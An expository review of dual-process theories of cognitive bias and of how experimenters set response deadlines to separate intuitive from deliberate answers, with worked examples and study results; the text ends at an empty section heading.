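# Dual-process accounts of cognitive bias and the use of response deadlines to isolate intuitive judgements

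## Two types of thinking and the biases they are meant to explain

Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways, one quick, automatic and nearly effortless, the other slow, deliberate and tiring. Psychologists use them mainly to explain cognitive biases, the errors that people repeatedly make in the same direction when they judge probabilities, check arguments or do simple sums. In the best-known version, quick thinking produces a tempting wrong answer and slow thinking fails to correct it. To record the tempting answer before any correction can happen, experimenters often set a response deadline, after which they accept no answer. What experimenters can learn from a deadline depends on exactly how the theories distinguish the two kinds of thinking.

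Suppose a psychologist draws one person at random from a group of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers and tells you only that this person is strong. Is the person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used problems of this kind, and in many earlier studies most people picked the boxer. But the person is much more likely to be an engineer. Even if 80% of boxers and only 20% of engineers would strike the psychologist as strong, the group would contain 4 strong boxers and 199 strong engineers, so a strong person drawn at random would be an engineer about 98% of the time.

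Psychologists call the proportions of the two groups the base rates, and the habit of overlooking them base-rate neglect. Here, "boxer" is the heuristic answer, the one that a belief, a stereotype or a salient number suggests. "Engineer" is the correct answer, which is shorthand for the one that standard logic or probability theory prescribes. In this literature, a bias is a systematic tendency towards the heuristic answer when it differs from the correct one.

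The same clash turns up in logic. Take the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." Experimenters ask whether the last sentence follows from the other two, and they tell participants to treat those two as true. Many people accept the argument, since roses are indeed flowers. But put "cats" in place of "roses" and the premises stay true while the conclusion becomes absurd, so the form of the argument guarantees nothing. Psychologists call this pull of a believable conclusion belief bias. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, give acceptance rates from three experiments that Jonathan Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, with four types of syllogism (a syllogism is an argument from two premises to a conclusion):

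| Argument | Conclusion | Belief and logic | Participants who accepted it | Participants who were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | Agree | 89% | 89% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | Clash | 56% | 56% |
| Invalid | Believable | Clash | 71% | 29% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | Agree | 10% | 90% |

Participants took logic into account. Averaged over the rows, they accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones. But they accepted believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones, and this effect of belief was larger when the argument was invalid.

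The third problem is arithmetic. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Almost everyone is tempted to answer 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, however, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Write *b* for the price of the ball in dollars, and the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so that

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, hence 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

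The ball costs 5 cents. In 2002, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick thought that people think of 10 cents because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and because 10 cents is roughly what a ball might cost (quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, 2018). The problem later became the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) as a simple measure of one type of cognitive ability.

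In all three cases the heuristic answer differs from the correct one, which makes them conflict problems. Researchers pair each with a no-conflict problem, a matched control in which the two answers agree. For the base-rate task they reverse the numbers, so that with 995 boxers and 5 engineers both the stereotype and the base rates favour the boxer. For the syllogism they swap the second premise with the conclusion. "All flowers need water. Roses are flowers. Roses need water" is valid as well as believable. The control helps separate bias from confusion. Someone who fails the no-conflict problem has probably misread it or guessed, because the heuristic leads to the right answer there. In the 1983 data, about nine in ten judgements were correct when belief and logic agreed, and fewer than half were correct when they clashed.

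Some critics object to the word "correct". A reasoner who follows Bayes's rule (the rule of probability theory for revising a probability in the light of evidence) should combine the base rates with the description, and a telling enough description can outweigh any base rate. For example, if a sample contains 995 men and 5 women and the person described is pregnant, that person is a woman. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have therefore argued that "neglecting" the base rate may not be an error. Bago and De Neys responded by using mild descriptions, such as "funny" or "kind", and lopsided samples. With 995 engineers and 5 boxers, a trait would have to be more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers to make "boxer" the more likely answer. They also say that they use the label "correct" for convenience, because others dispute whether logic and probability theory are the right standards.

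### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the main developers of dual-process theory, define the two types of thinking by how they run. Type 1 processing, or intuitive processing, is autonomous, meaning that it starts whenever its trigger appears, without any decision by the person. It also uses very little working memory, the small mental store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. For example, a literate adult cannot look at the word on a stop sign without reading it. Evans and Stanovich also include some processes of emotional regulation, the learning of patterns without noticing, and any association or rule practised until it runs by itself.

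Type 2 processing, or deliberate processing, needs working memory and controlled attention. According to Evans and Stanovich, it also allows cognitive decoupling, Stanovich's term for keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs. The roses argument shows why this takes effort. To see that the conclusion does not follow, a person has to suppose that the premises are true and imagine a world in which roses need water but are not flowers, without confusing it with the real one. The bat-and-ball problem is similarly demanding because the solver has to keep the ball's price in mind as an unknown while relating two sums to it.

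The distinction between intuition and reflection is ancient, but the experimental theory began in the 1970s with a card puzzle. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, told them that every card had a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and without a 3 can break the rule. Around one person in ten answers correctly. Most choose A and 3, or A alone. According to *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008), the term "dual process" first appeared in this field in the title of a 1975 paper by Wason and Evans about these choices. People seemed to be picking the cards that the rule mentioned, which Wason and Evans called matching bias. But participants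 explained their choices as attempts to prove the rule true or false, and didn't mention matching. Wason and Evans concluded that the choices had an unconscious cause and that the conscious reasoning was a rationalisation made afterwards.

In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), Steven Sloman distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity and by what tends to occur together, from a rule-based system, which works on symbols with logical structure. He stressed that the two can produce different solutions to the same problem at the same time. In a 1999 book, Stanovich compared about a dozen dual-process theories and gave their two halves the neutral names System 1 and System 2. He and his colleague Richard West also studied individual differences, and found that people with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, more often gave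 the correct answer on a range of such problems. Kahneman adopted the two names in his 2002 work with Frederick, and his popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous.

Evans and Stanovich have since given up the names "System 1" and "System 2", because "System 1" sounds like one thing in one part of the brain and they think it is a loose set of many mechanisms. They went back to the older terms "Type 1" and "Type 2", which commit them only to two kinds of processing. A sceptic may doubt even that, and Evans himself remarked in 2008 that the only firm basis for all these theories might be a single conscious working memory system "and everything else".

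### How the default-interventionist model explains bias

To explain why people make errors, a theorist has to say how the two types of processing interact, not just define them. Theorists fall into two camps on this question.

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold what Evans named the default-interventionist view, in which a Type 1 answer comes first and Type 2 thinking may then correct it. In the boxer problem, the word "strong" triggers the stereotype, and "boxer" comes to mind as the default with almost no effort. If Type 2 thinking does not engage, or accepts the default with little checking, the person says "boxer". Type 2 thinking can also intervene by holding back the default, weighing 995 engineers against 5 boxers and answering "engineer" instead, or it can intervene but make a mistake.

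Kahneman and Frederick observed that, at the default stage, people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, which they called attribute substitution. For example, when asked how likely it is that a person is a boxer, people may instead judge how much the person sounds like a boxer. Evans and Stanovich think people normally rely on defaults because working memory is limited, which makes them what social psychologists have long called "cognitive misers".

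On this account, whether people override their first answer depends partly on how right it feels and how inclined they are to check. People who are confident of their first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Cognitive ability also matters, but Stanovich links it to the capacity to carry an override through, which he separates from the disposition to start one. A clever person who sees no need to check will therefore still say "10 cents".

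The model predicts that on a conflict problem the typical person starts with the heuristic answer and reaches the correct one, if at all, only afterwards, through Type 2 thinking. This prediction assumes that only Type 2 processing can produce the correct answer on such problems, an assumption critics call exclusivity. Frederick offered informal support for this order, reporting that people who solved his test had often considered the wrong answer first, judging by their own accounts and what they scribbled in the margin. Bago and De Neys point out that he gave no figures for how often this happened. In their own experiments, which tested the order directly, many first answers were correct.

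The rival account is a parallel model, which Evans calls parallel-competitive. In Sloman's version, Type 1 and Type 2 processing both start as soon as the problem appears, each produces its own answer, and the person resolves any conflict between them. On this account, a person who says "boxer" did deliberate, but the deliberate answer either lost the competition or had not arrived when the person responded. Sloman's main evidence is what he calls simultaneous contradictory belief, in which a person can see that the roses argument is invalid and still feel that its conclusion is right. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) replied in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* that such contradictory beliefs are not evidence for separate systems.

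Evans and Stanovich object to the parallel model on practical grounds. Type 1 processing is much faster, so if both types are to influence the response, "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse". They also think the model is wasteful, since it would use working memory on every trivial problem. Both objections are reasonable, but neither is an experimental result. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also less clear than the labels suggest. Evans (2003), in *In two minds*, quotes Kahneman and Frederick as assuming that the two systems can run concurrently and compete for control of the response, but in 2008 he classed their theory as default-interventionist.

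The choice between the models matters less than one might expect when using a deadline. Bago and De Neys note that Type 2 processing is slow and demanding in both models, so under either one, a person who has to answer almost at once should have little to give except the Type 1 answer.

### Defining features and mere correlates

Lists of the differences between the two types of thinking used to be long. Type 1 was fast, unconscious, associative, automatic, tied to context and prone to bias, and Type 2 was slow, conscious, rule-based, controlled, abstract and correct. Such lists were easy to criticise. Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer observed that six two-way distinctions give 64 possible combinations, and that a theory that requires all six to align allows only two of them. Much thinking fits one of the other 62 combinations.

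Evans and Stanovich answered by narrowing the definition of the types to two features, whether a process is autonomous and whether it needs working memory (with the decoupling that working memory supports). They treat all the other listed features, including speed and correctness, as typical correlates, which often accompany one type but need not. They call the demand that all the features always occur together a straw man. The reply is fair, but it defines the types by features that are hard to observe, whereas experimenters can record speed and correctness directly.

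Evans and Stanovich describe as a persistent fallacy the idea that Type 1 thinking is to blame for all errors and that Type 2 thinking is always correct. In Wason's card puzzle, people tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, which leads them to the wrong answer on the original version. But if the rule is changed to "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", the cards that could break it are A and 3, so the same bias produces the correct answer. Familiar content can also help. When the rule concerned drinking age and the cards stood for people in a bar, about three in four participants in one study correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Evans attributes the improvement to prior knowledge, a Type 1 influence. Type 1 thinking tends to do well where the cues that a person has practised on are still reliable. It does badly where those cues are missing,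 or where someone else, such as an advertiser, has arranged them for profit.

Type 2 thinking can also lead to errors. People can overload themselves by deliberating too much. They can search selectively, looking for cases that support a conclusion they believe and for cases that refute one they don't. They can also put effort into defending a choice that was wrong from the start, as Wason and Evans's participants did. A correct answer may also involve no reasoning, since guessing gets about half of two-option problems right. Evans and Stanovich still expect correct answers to be associated with Type 2 thinking on the usual laboratory tasks, because those tasks are hard to solve from experience and people are instructed to make an effort. This expectation applies to tasks of that kind, and whether an answer is correct does not by itself show which type of thinking produced it.

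Speed matters more here because a deadline limits only the time a person has, but speed is not part of the definition of either type. A fast answer may come from Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich acknowledge that a person can apply explicit rules in working memory quickly and casually as well as slowly and carefully, and brief deliberation could well take only a few seconds. Evans lists the belief that fast processing must be Type 1 among the field's common fallacies. A slow answer need not be deliberate either, since a person may read slowly or hesitate between two intuitions.

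The mistake has the same form as the roses argument: all Type 1 answers are fast, this answer was fast, so this answer was Type 1. The conclusion is probably often true, but it does not follow from the premises, and here even the first premise is only a rule of thumb. To draw the conclusion, an experimenter needs the further premise that only Type 1 processing could have produced an answer in the time allowed. As Bago and De Neys complain, the theory implies only that Type 1 processing is faster than Type 2 processing, and it does not specify how many seconds an answer can take and still count as intuitive.

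## How a deadline is supposed to reveal an intuitive answer

To get from "this answer was fast" to "this answer was intuitive", an experimenter needs more than the premise that deliberation is too slow. Let *t* be the time limit, counted from the moment the question appears. The full inference has four premises:

1. Type 2 processing of this problem cannot finish before *t*.
2. Type 1 processing of this problem can.
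3. The deadline changes nothing else, neither what people read nor how they choose.
4. The answers that the experimenter keeps for analysis are neither guesses nor a biased sample.

Therefore, the answers that people give before *t* are Type 1 answers.

Premise 1 applies to one problem at a time, since adding 3 and 4 deliberately takes about a second and finding the price of the ball takes most people longer. The premise also assumes that Type 2 processing starts when the timer starts. Cho, Teoh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative control is more than just reactive* that it can start earlier. They distinguish reactive control, which some event triggers, from proactive control, which people set up before the event. In food-choice studies they cite, people told to think about their health called up health information faster when they saw the food. Similarly, a participant in a reasoning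 experiment could decide, after the first few problems, always to compare the sizes of the two groups first. On the tenth problem, "engineer" would then come to mind almost at once because of deliberation minutes earlier.

Premise 2 fails for anyone who can't read the problem before *t*, and it can also fail when an intuition takes a while to form.

The conclusion could be true even if premise 3 were false. If hurried people skipped the word "strong" and saw only the numbers, their answer, "engineer", might still be intuitive. But experimenters want to know which answer comes to mind first when people read the whole problem at their own pace, and for that they need premise 3. There is some reason to doubt it, because Cho and colleagues cite a study in which selfish people, when short of time, looked first at what they stood to gain.

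Premise 4 covers two dangers, guessing and missing data. In one experiment, Bago and De Neys discarded 12% of trials because the participant had not answered in time. If 40% of the remaining answers in such an experiment were correct, correct answers would make up 35% of all trials. Had participants answered every trial, the share correct could have been anywhere between 35% and 47%. If the late trials came from people who were busy deliberating, dropping them helps isolate intuitive answers. If they came from slow readers, dropping them leaves a sample of quick readers, who may reason differently.

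The inference also assumes that every answer other than a guess comes from one type of processing or the other. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, side with critics who think speed and effort reveal little about the underlying process. On a single-process account, in which fast and slow answers come from one mechanism, a deadline would show only what that mechanism produces in less time.

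### The difference test and the survival test

Psychologists have used deadlines to support two different conclusions. In the first use, which can be called the difference test, they compare people who answer under a deadline with people who have unlimited time. If correct answers are rarer under the deadline, some correct answers depend on deliberation. De Neys (2023) explains in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that this reasoning was part of the original case for exclusivity.

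In the second use, the survival test, experimenters check whether people still give correct answers under the deadline. If they do, those answers can be intuitive. The most common version is the two-response method, in which a person answers immediately, then sees the problem again and gives a final answer without a time limit. Experimenters often add a cognitive load to the first stage, such as remembering a pattern of dots, to occupy the working memory that Type 2 processing needs. The first answers show whether people who end up correct started with the heuristic answer, as the default-interventionist model predicts.

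The same data can pass both the difference test and the survival test. De Neys cites a large study in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave people a wide range of classic bias tasks and made deliberation harder for some of them. Average accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. The drop can be taken as passing the difference test, and the correct answers that remained as passing the survival test. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, correct answers typically become only slightly less common in experiments with load and time pressure.

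The two readings are compatible, since some correct answers may need deliberation while others don't. But the strict form of exclusivity fits the figures badly. If the constraints had stopped all deliberation and only deliberation could produce correct answers, few correct answers should have remained apart from lucky guesses. With two options, however, guessing alone could account for many of them.

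The two tests depend to different degrees on the four premises. The difference test depends most on premise 3, because any harm a deadline does will look like the loss of deliberation. A person who misreads a problem in a hurry gets it wrong whether or not deliberation would have helped. No-conflict problems provide a partial check. If accuracy falls on conflict problems but not on the matched no-conflict problems, misreading is a less likely cause. The check is only partial because the heuristic can lead a careless reader to the right answer on a no-conflict problem.

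On the other hand, the difference test requires only a weaker version of premise 1. A limit that stops only half of the people who would have deliberated should still reduce the proportion of correct answers, though by less than a stricter limit would.

The survival test works only if premise 1 holds completely, because any deliberation that finishes in time will be counted as an intuition. Failures of premise 3 matter less. If hurry makes people read badly, they will mostly give fewer correct answers, and the correct answers that remain were given despite the hurry. The exception is when hurried people use a shortcut that happens to give the right answer, such as always choosing the larger group.

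As a result, no choice of *t* is cautious for both tests. With a lax deadline, the difference test misses a real effect and the survival test counts deliberate answers as intuitive. A harsh deadline has roughly the opposite effect, but it also produces guesses, which distort both tests. Suppose 30% of people solve a two-option problem without a time limit, and a deadline makes one person in five guess but changes nothing else. Accuracy then rises to 34% (80% of 30, plus 20% of 50). On a hard problem, guessing can therefore hide a real loss of deliberation in the difference test and produce correct answers that are wrongly counted as intuitive in the survival test.

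This asymmetry weakens one of De Neys's arguments. He points out that the two-response studies use the same constraints and logic as the studies dual-process theorists once cited to support exclusivity, so it would be inconsistent to trust a time limit when it reduces correct answers and dismiss it when people still answer correctly. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the early studies isolated intuition completely. But a theorist can consistently hold that a 10-second limit is strict enough to show that deliberation matters but not that it is unnecessary.

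### How experimenters choose the number of seconds

The two-response studies here most often set the deadline with a reading pretest. A separate group of people reads the same problems without trying to solve them and clicks on any answer, and their average time becomes the deadline. Bago and De Neys arrived at 3 seconds this way for their very short problems. *Adieu Bias*, a study of training against reasoning errors, reports the same limit as the time needed to read the problem, move the mouse and click. Longer texts get longer deadlines. In the pretest for *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks*, which compares reasoning on screens and on paper, 28 people took an average of 6.77 seconds per question, so the deadline was 7 seconds. In the pretest for *Reasoning about climate change*, 101 people took an average of 27.3 seconds to read the arguments,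 and the deadline was 28 seconds.

A deadline that gives people only enough time to read a problem is meant to leave them little time for reasoning. This assumes that people read first and reason afterwards. Bago and De Neys acknowledge that the two can't be strictly separated, and call their time limit a practical criterion.

Basing the deadline on an average is also a problem because reading speeds vary. In the climate pretest, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 34 seconds, more than the average. Under the 28-second deadline, someone who reads an argument in 15 seconds has 13 seconds left, which is long enough to solve the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who needs 40 seconds to read it can't answer the question properly.

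People also don't keep to the pretest pace under a deadline. The kind of average Bago and De Neys used lies near the middle of the reading times, so a large minority of the pretest readings, perhaps close to half, probably took longer than 3 seconds. Yet participants missed the real deadline on only 12% of trials. The pretest can't show whether they read faster than the pretest group, which would leave some of them time to think, or read less of the problem, which would go against premise 3.

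Other experimenters base the deadline on how long people take without one. Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, studied whether adolescents lie about having found three differences between two pictures. In a pilot, 45 adolescents took an average of 2,461 milliseconds to respond without a time limit. Following earlier researchers, Yin and Zhang set the deadline at about half of this, 1,200 milliseconds.

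Setting the deadline at half the average response time makes people feel hurried, since almost everyone has to answer faster than usual. But it filters out deliberation only if deliberation normally takes up a good part of the response time. If most people answer intuitively even without a limit, the deadline cuts into reading and intuition, and if everyone deliberates at length, it may leave plenty of time to deliberate. Yin and Zhang's pilot participants had also looked at the pictures for up to four seconds before the question appeared, and the question was the same every time, so they could have made up their minds before timing began.

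A variant sets the deadline at the point by which roughly a quarter of untimed answers have come in. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks*, asked people to rate how well a fast or a slow thinker reasons. Without a limit, people took 20.6 seconds on average to read a description and fill in three rating scales, and 12.1 seconds when there was only one scale. The deadlines were 12 and 6 seconds, respectively. The method treats the time taken by the fastest quarter as close to the minimum for reading and rating, but some of those answers may have involved quick deliberation.

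The simplest method is to choose a limit directly, and Yin and Zhang note that earlier researchers often chose one between 2 and 10 seconds. This assumes that the same limit is equally tight for every task, but the pretests suggest otherwise. Ten seconds is about one and a half times as long as people needed to read a question in the screen-and-paper study, but about a third of what they needed for a climate argument. Longer texts need longer limits. When Valerie Thompson and Gordon Pennycook set a deadline for traditional base-rate problems, which include long personality descriptions, pilot tests led them to allow 12 seconds. Bago and De Neys thought this left ample time for Type 2 processing, and they used a much shorter version of the problem instead.

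Researchers can also try to elicit intuitive answers without a deadline. Forst and Glöckner told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and another to take their time and reflect. They set no strict limit because it would have cut short the decision times they wanted to analyse. Without a limit, however, premise 1 depends on participants following the instructions.

### The threshold problem

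Dual-process theory does not specify a time limit, so the experimenter has to choose one, whatever the method. If people still answer correctly under a 3-second limit, a defender of exclusivity can reply that some of them deliberated for two and a half seconds. If they still answer correctly under a 2-second limit, the defender can suggest one and a half. De Neys accepts that nobody can ever be completely sure that participants did not deliberate, and he writes that exclusivity therefore "cannot be empirically falsified".

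How much deliberation could slip through a deadline depends on how fast people deliberate. Here is an invented example. Suppose that 40% of people deliberate from the moment they see a problem, and that their finishing times, reading included, follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Everyone who has not finished by the deadline gives an intuitive answer instead. The share of all answers that are deliberate is then

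0.4 × Φ((*t* − *m*)/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its mean. With a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, a 3-second deadline falls 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.09. So 9% of the deliberators beat the deadline, and their answers make up 4% of the total. If deliberation is somewhat quicker, the picture changes a good deal:

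| Deliberators' finishing times | Beat a 3 s deadline | Share of all answers | Beat a 2 s deadline | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5 s, SD 1.5 s | 9% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Mean 3.5 s, SD 1 s | 31% | 12% | 7% | 3% |

Real response times have a longer tail on the slow side than a normal distribution. If they followed skewed (lognormal) curves with the same means and standard deviations, about 6% and 34% of deliberators would answer within 3 seconds, which is not very different from the shares under normal curves.

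Experimenters don't know which row applies to their experiment. They can't directly measure when deliberation finishes, because they would first have to know which answers were deliberate.

Researchers can tighten the limits, however. In response to the threshold problem, De Neys says that two-response studies usually combine a deadline with a load, and that a shorter deadline or a heavier load typically leaves the results unchanged. The invented example supports this argument. If the quick deliberators in the bottom row were responsible for the surviving correct answers, moving the deadline from 3 seconds to 2 should cut correct answers by about 10 percentage points, which a large experiment ought to detect. In the top row the loss would be less than 3 points and easy to miss, but deliberation accounted for few answers there.

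To explain a stable result, a defender of exclusivity therefore has to suppose that people deliberate too fast for either limit to stop them. That is possible, but it largely abandons the idea that Type 2 processing is slow. It also makes the difference test harder to explain, because the same deadlines would then cut off no deliberation.

The strength of the reply depends on how far the experimenters tightened the limits. De Neys and Raoelison cut the deadline from 6 seconds to 5.5 and replaced a pattern of four crosses in a 3 × 3 grid with five crosses in a 4 × 4 grid. People still rated deliberate thinkers as better reasoners. Half a second is a small change, so most of the extra pressure probably came from the harder pattern. De Neys and Raoelison also had to exclude 43 of 240 participants for missing too many deadlines or failing the memory task too often, compared with 5 of 240 under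 the milder limits. Tightening the limits makes premise 1 more secure but premise 4 less secure.

The threshold problem also applies to the opposing view. If correct answers disappeared under a 1-second limit, someone who believes in logical intuitions (Type 1 tendencies towards the correct answer) could say that such intuitions take 1.5 seconds. So neither side has to accept an unfavourable result.

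In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, the philosopher Dewey recommends that researchers should class answers only as more or less likely to come from intuition, and then test the classification. In the invented example, suppose that 30% of answers under the 3-second deadline are correct, and that everyone who finishes deliberating is correct. Deliberation then produces about one in eight of the correct answers if it is slow, and about two in five if it is quick. In both cases a correct answer is more likely to be intuitive than deliberate, but if deliberation is quick, the margin is much too small to treat every correct answer as an intuition.

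Dewey also distinguishes generating an answer from selecting it. A person may think of an answer intuitively but select it only because they deliberate about it. A deadline reveals at most which answer a person had selected before it expired. Someone who clicks on "boxer" after 3 seconds may also have thought of "engineer".

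## Experiments in which time limits increased biased answers

In a much-cited 2005 experiment, Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave people syllogisms to judge either without a time limit or within 10 seconds. People with the time limit showed more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions. Both effects were substantial and statistically significant, and Evans and Curtis-Holmes had predicted them from dual-process theory.

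In the 2005 experiment, the influence of logic fell while the influence of belief grew. Guessing can't explain this pattern. A person who guesses accepts every kind of argument equally often, so if hurry had merely turned some reasoners into guessers, both influences would have shrunk. In the 1983 experiments, for example, the gap in acceptance rates was 32 percentage points between valid and invalid arguments and 47 between believable and unbelievable conclusions. If a quarter of people had guessed, those gaps would have dropped to 24 and about 35.

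Misreading is harder to rule out. Someone who skims the premises and judges only the last line will also show a smaller *L* and a larger *B*. Ten seconds is probably enough for most people to read three short sentences, but perhaps not as carefully as they would without a time limit.

Time limits do not always increase biased answers. In 2009, Evans, Handley and Bacon found that less time did not increase belief bias in inferences from causal "if … then" statements. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected people's accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones, and they list time and cognitive ability as further influences.

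### Slow correct answers and a memory load

If correct answers need deliberation, they should take longer than heuristic ones even without a time limit. In 2006, De Neys examined this with the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In the classic example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination, and many rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". People who solved such problems correctly took longer than people who didn't, as Andrzejewska, Berkay and colleagues (2013) report in *(In)accurate Intuition*. Syllogisms give similar results. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided participants into three groups by how far they followed logic, and the group that followed it least and showed the most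 belief bias responded rapidly.

These response times fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Careful people may be both slower and more often right, for reasons unrelated to correcting an intuition. Hesitation between two intuitions would also slow people down.

A cognitive load avoids the first problem because the experimenter decides which participants receive it. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, also published in 2006, De Neys gave 308 psychology students eight syllogisms, four with a conflict and four without. Before each syllogism, some students saw a pattern of dots in a 3 × 3 grid for 850 milliseconds, which they had to reproduce after answering. The high load was four scattered dots and the low load was three dots in a row. A third group had no dots to remember. Students with the high load still placed about 89% of the dots correctly, so they had not ignored the pattern.

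Accuracy on conflict problems fell steadily as the load increased, but the load made no difference on no-conflict problems. De Neys concluded that overriding a belief draws on working memory and that going along with one does not.

The two gaps from the 2005 experiment make this result easier to interpret. If the four types of syllogism are equally common, then

accuracy on no-conflict problems = 50% + (*L* + *B*)/2,

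accuracy on conflict problems = 50% + (*L* − *B*)/2.

Accuracy can fall on conflict problems and stay level on the others only if *B* rises by as much as *L* falls. A 16-point drop on conflict problems, for instance, would mean that *L* fell by 16 points and *B* rose by 16. If load had only weakened logic, *L* would have fallen, *B* would have stayed the same, and accuracy would have fallen equally on both kinds of problem. So the students under load appear to have replaced logic with belief, as the default-interventionist model predicts.

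The load may instead have made participants read badly. De Neys argues that poor comprehension would have hurt the no-conflict problems too, but as with deadlines, this check is only partial. However, his students were distracted by a memory task but could read at their own pace, whereas the 2005 participants had a deadline. Since the two methods have different side effects and both shifted answers towards belief, the loss of deliberation is the more economical explanation. The load also bears more directly on the theory, because Type 2 processing is defined by its need for working memory and not by its slowness.

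De Neys also used the load to test whether people who reason poorly deliberate at all. He measured the students' working memory capacity by how many words they could remember while doing simple sums, and split them into thirds. Under the high load, accuracy on conflict problems was 22% lower than without a load for the third with the least capacity, 16% lower for the middle third and 13% lower for the top third. The 13% drop was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the thirds. But if the students with the least capacity relied entirely on heuristics, the load should not have lowered their accuracy. The drop means that people with little working memory capacity do use it to solve these problems, though they succeed less often than people with more.

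### A larger test across six biases

In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll tested far more people on a wider range of tasks. The fall from 62% to 52% that De Neys cites comes from their study. In the main comparison, 1,471 people recruited online answered 12 questions, two on each of six biases. Lawson and colleagues told 240 of them to give the first answer that came to mind, as fast as possible, and 237 to reflect deeply before answering. A control group of 746 got no advice about speed, and another 248 could win a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. To strengthen the fast and slow instructions, they had people in those two groups write a few sentences about the instructions, rate how willing they were to follow them and read a reminder with every question.

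Nobody in the study faced a deadline or a memory task. The 62% comes from the slow group, which was told to reflect. The control group, which worked at its own pace, scored 59%. The fast group scored about 7 points lower than the control group, and the slow group scored less than 3 points higher, a difference that was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. Hurrying therefore accounts for about 70% of the 9.4-point gap between the fast and slow groups, and the instruction to reflect accounts for the rest.

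The size of the loss varied by task. The last column shows the score that random clicking would produce, given the answer options.

| Bias | What counts as correct | Slow | Control | Fast | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Ranking "bank teller and feminist" below each part alone | 42% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Probability matching | Predicting "1" every time from a deck with seven 1s and three 2s | 38% | 36% | 30% | under 1% |
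| Default bias | Accepting a vaccine with a 5% risk of death over a flu with a 10% risk | 73% | 71% | 72% | 33% |
| Base-rate neglect | Giving 20% or less when 10% of the group are engineers and the description says little | 77% | 71% | 63% | 24% |
| Denominator neglect | Drawing from a tray with 1 winning marble in 10, not 4 in 50 | 71% | 69% | 55% | 33% |
| Covariation | Asking for all four groups of rats when testing a drug | 69% | 67% | 59% | 20% |

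Answering quickly worsened performance most on denominator neglect, the tendency to look at the number of winning marbles and overlook the size of the tray, and did not worsen it on default bias. With only 240 people in the fast group, a four-point difference on one task could easily be chance, but the overall drop in performance was clear. Lawson and colleagues had also tested the instructions on the bat-and-ball problem in a pilot, and 22% of the fast group and 35% of the slow group gave the correct price.

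The large effect on denominator neglect doesn't extend to every problem about ratios. Agnoli (2016), in *Intuition and analytic processes in probabilistic reasoning*, had adolescents and undergraduates compare a 9-in-10 chance with chances of 85 in 95, 90 in 100 and 95 in 105. Time pressure did not affect their performance. The differences may have been too small for extra time to help, since 85 in 95 and 95 in 105 each differ from 9 in 10 by only about half a percentage point, whereas the best tray in Lawson and colleagues' marble problem was better by two percentage points.

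Agnoli also found that intelligence, numeracy and cognitive reflection predicted performance, but only under time pressure. This seems to conflict with the view that able people do better because they deliberate, since a time limit should reduce their advantage. Agnoli interprets the result as support for fuzzy-trace theory, in which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd treat intuition as an advanced way of thinking that works on the gist of a problem. Another possible explanation is that able people deliberate faster, which matters most when time is short.

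Andrzejewska and colleagues (2013) planned to test fuzzy-trace theory against traditional dual-process theories using the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an independent event has become less likely because it has just happened. For example, a roulette player might bet on black because red has come up several times in a row. One group would have unlimited time, and another would have 5 seconds more than it takes to read the question. The researchers predicted that people with high cognitive ability or statistical expertise would do equally well in both groups. They wrote the paper while still collecting data, so it provides no evidence that time limits increase the gambler's fallacy.

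### What the losses leave unexplained

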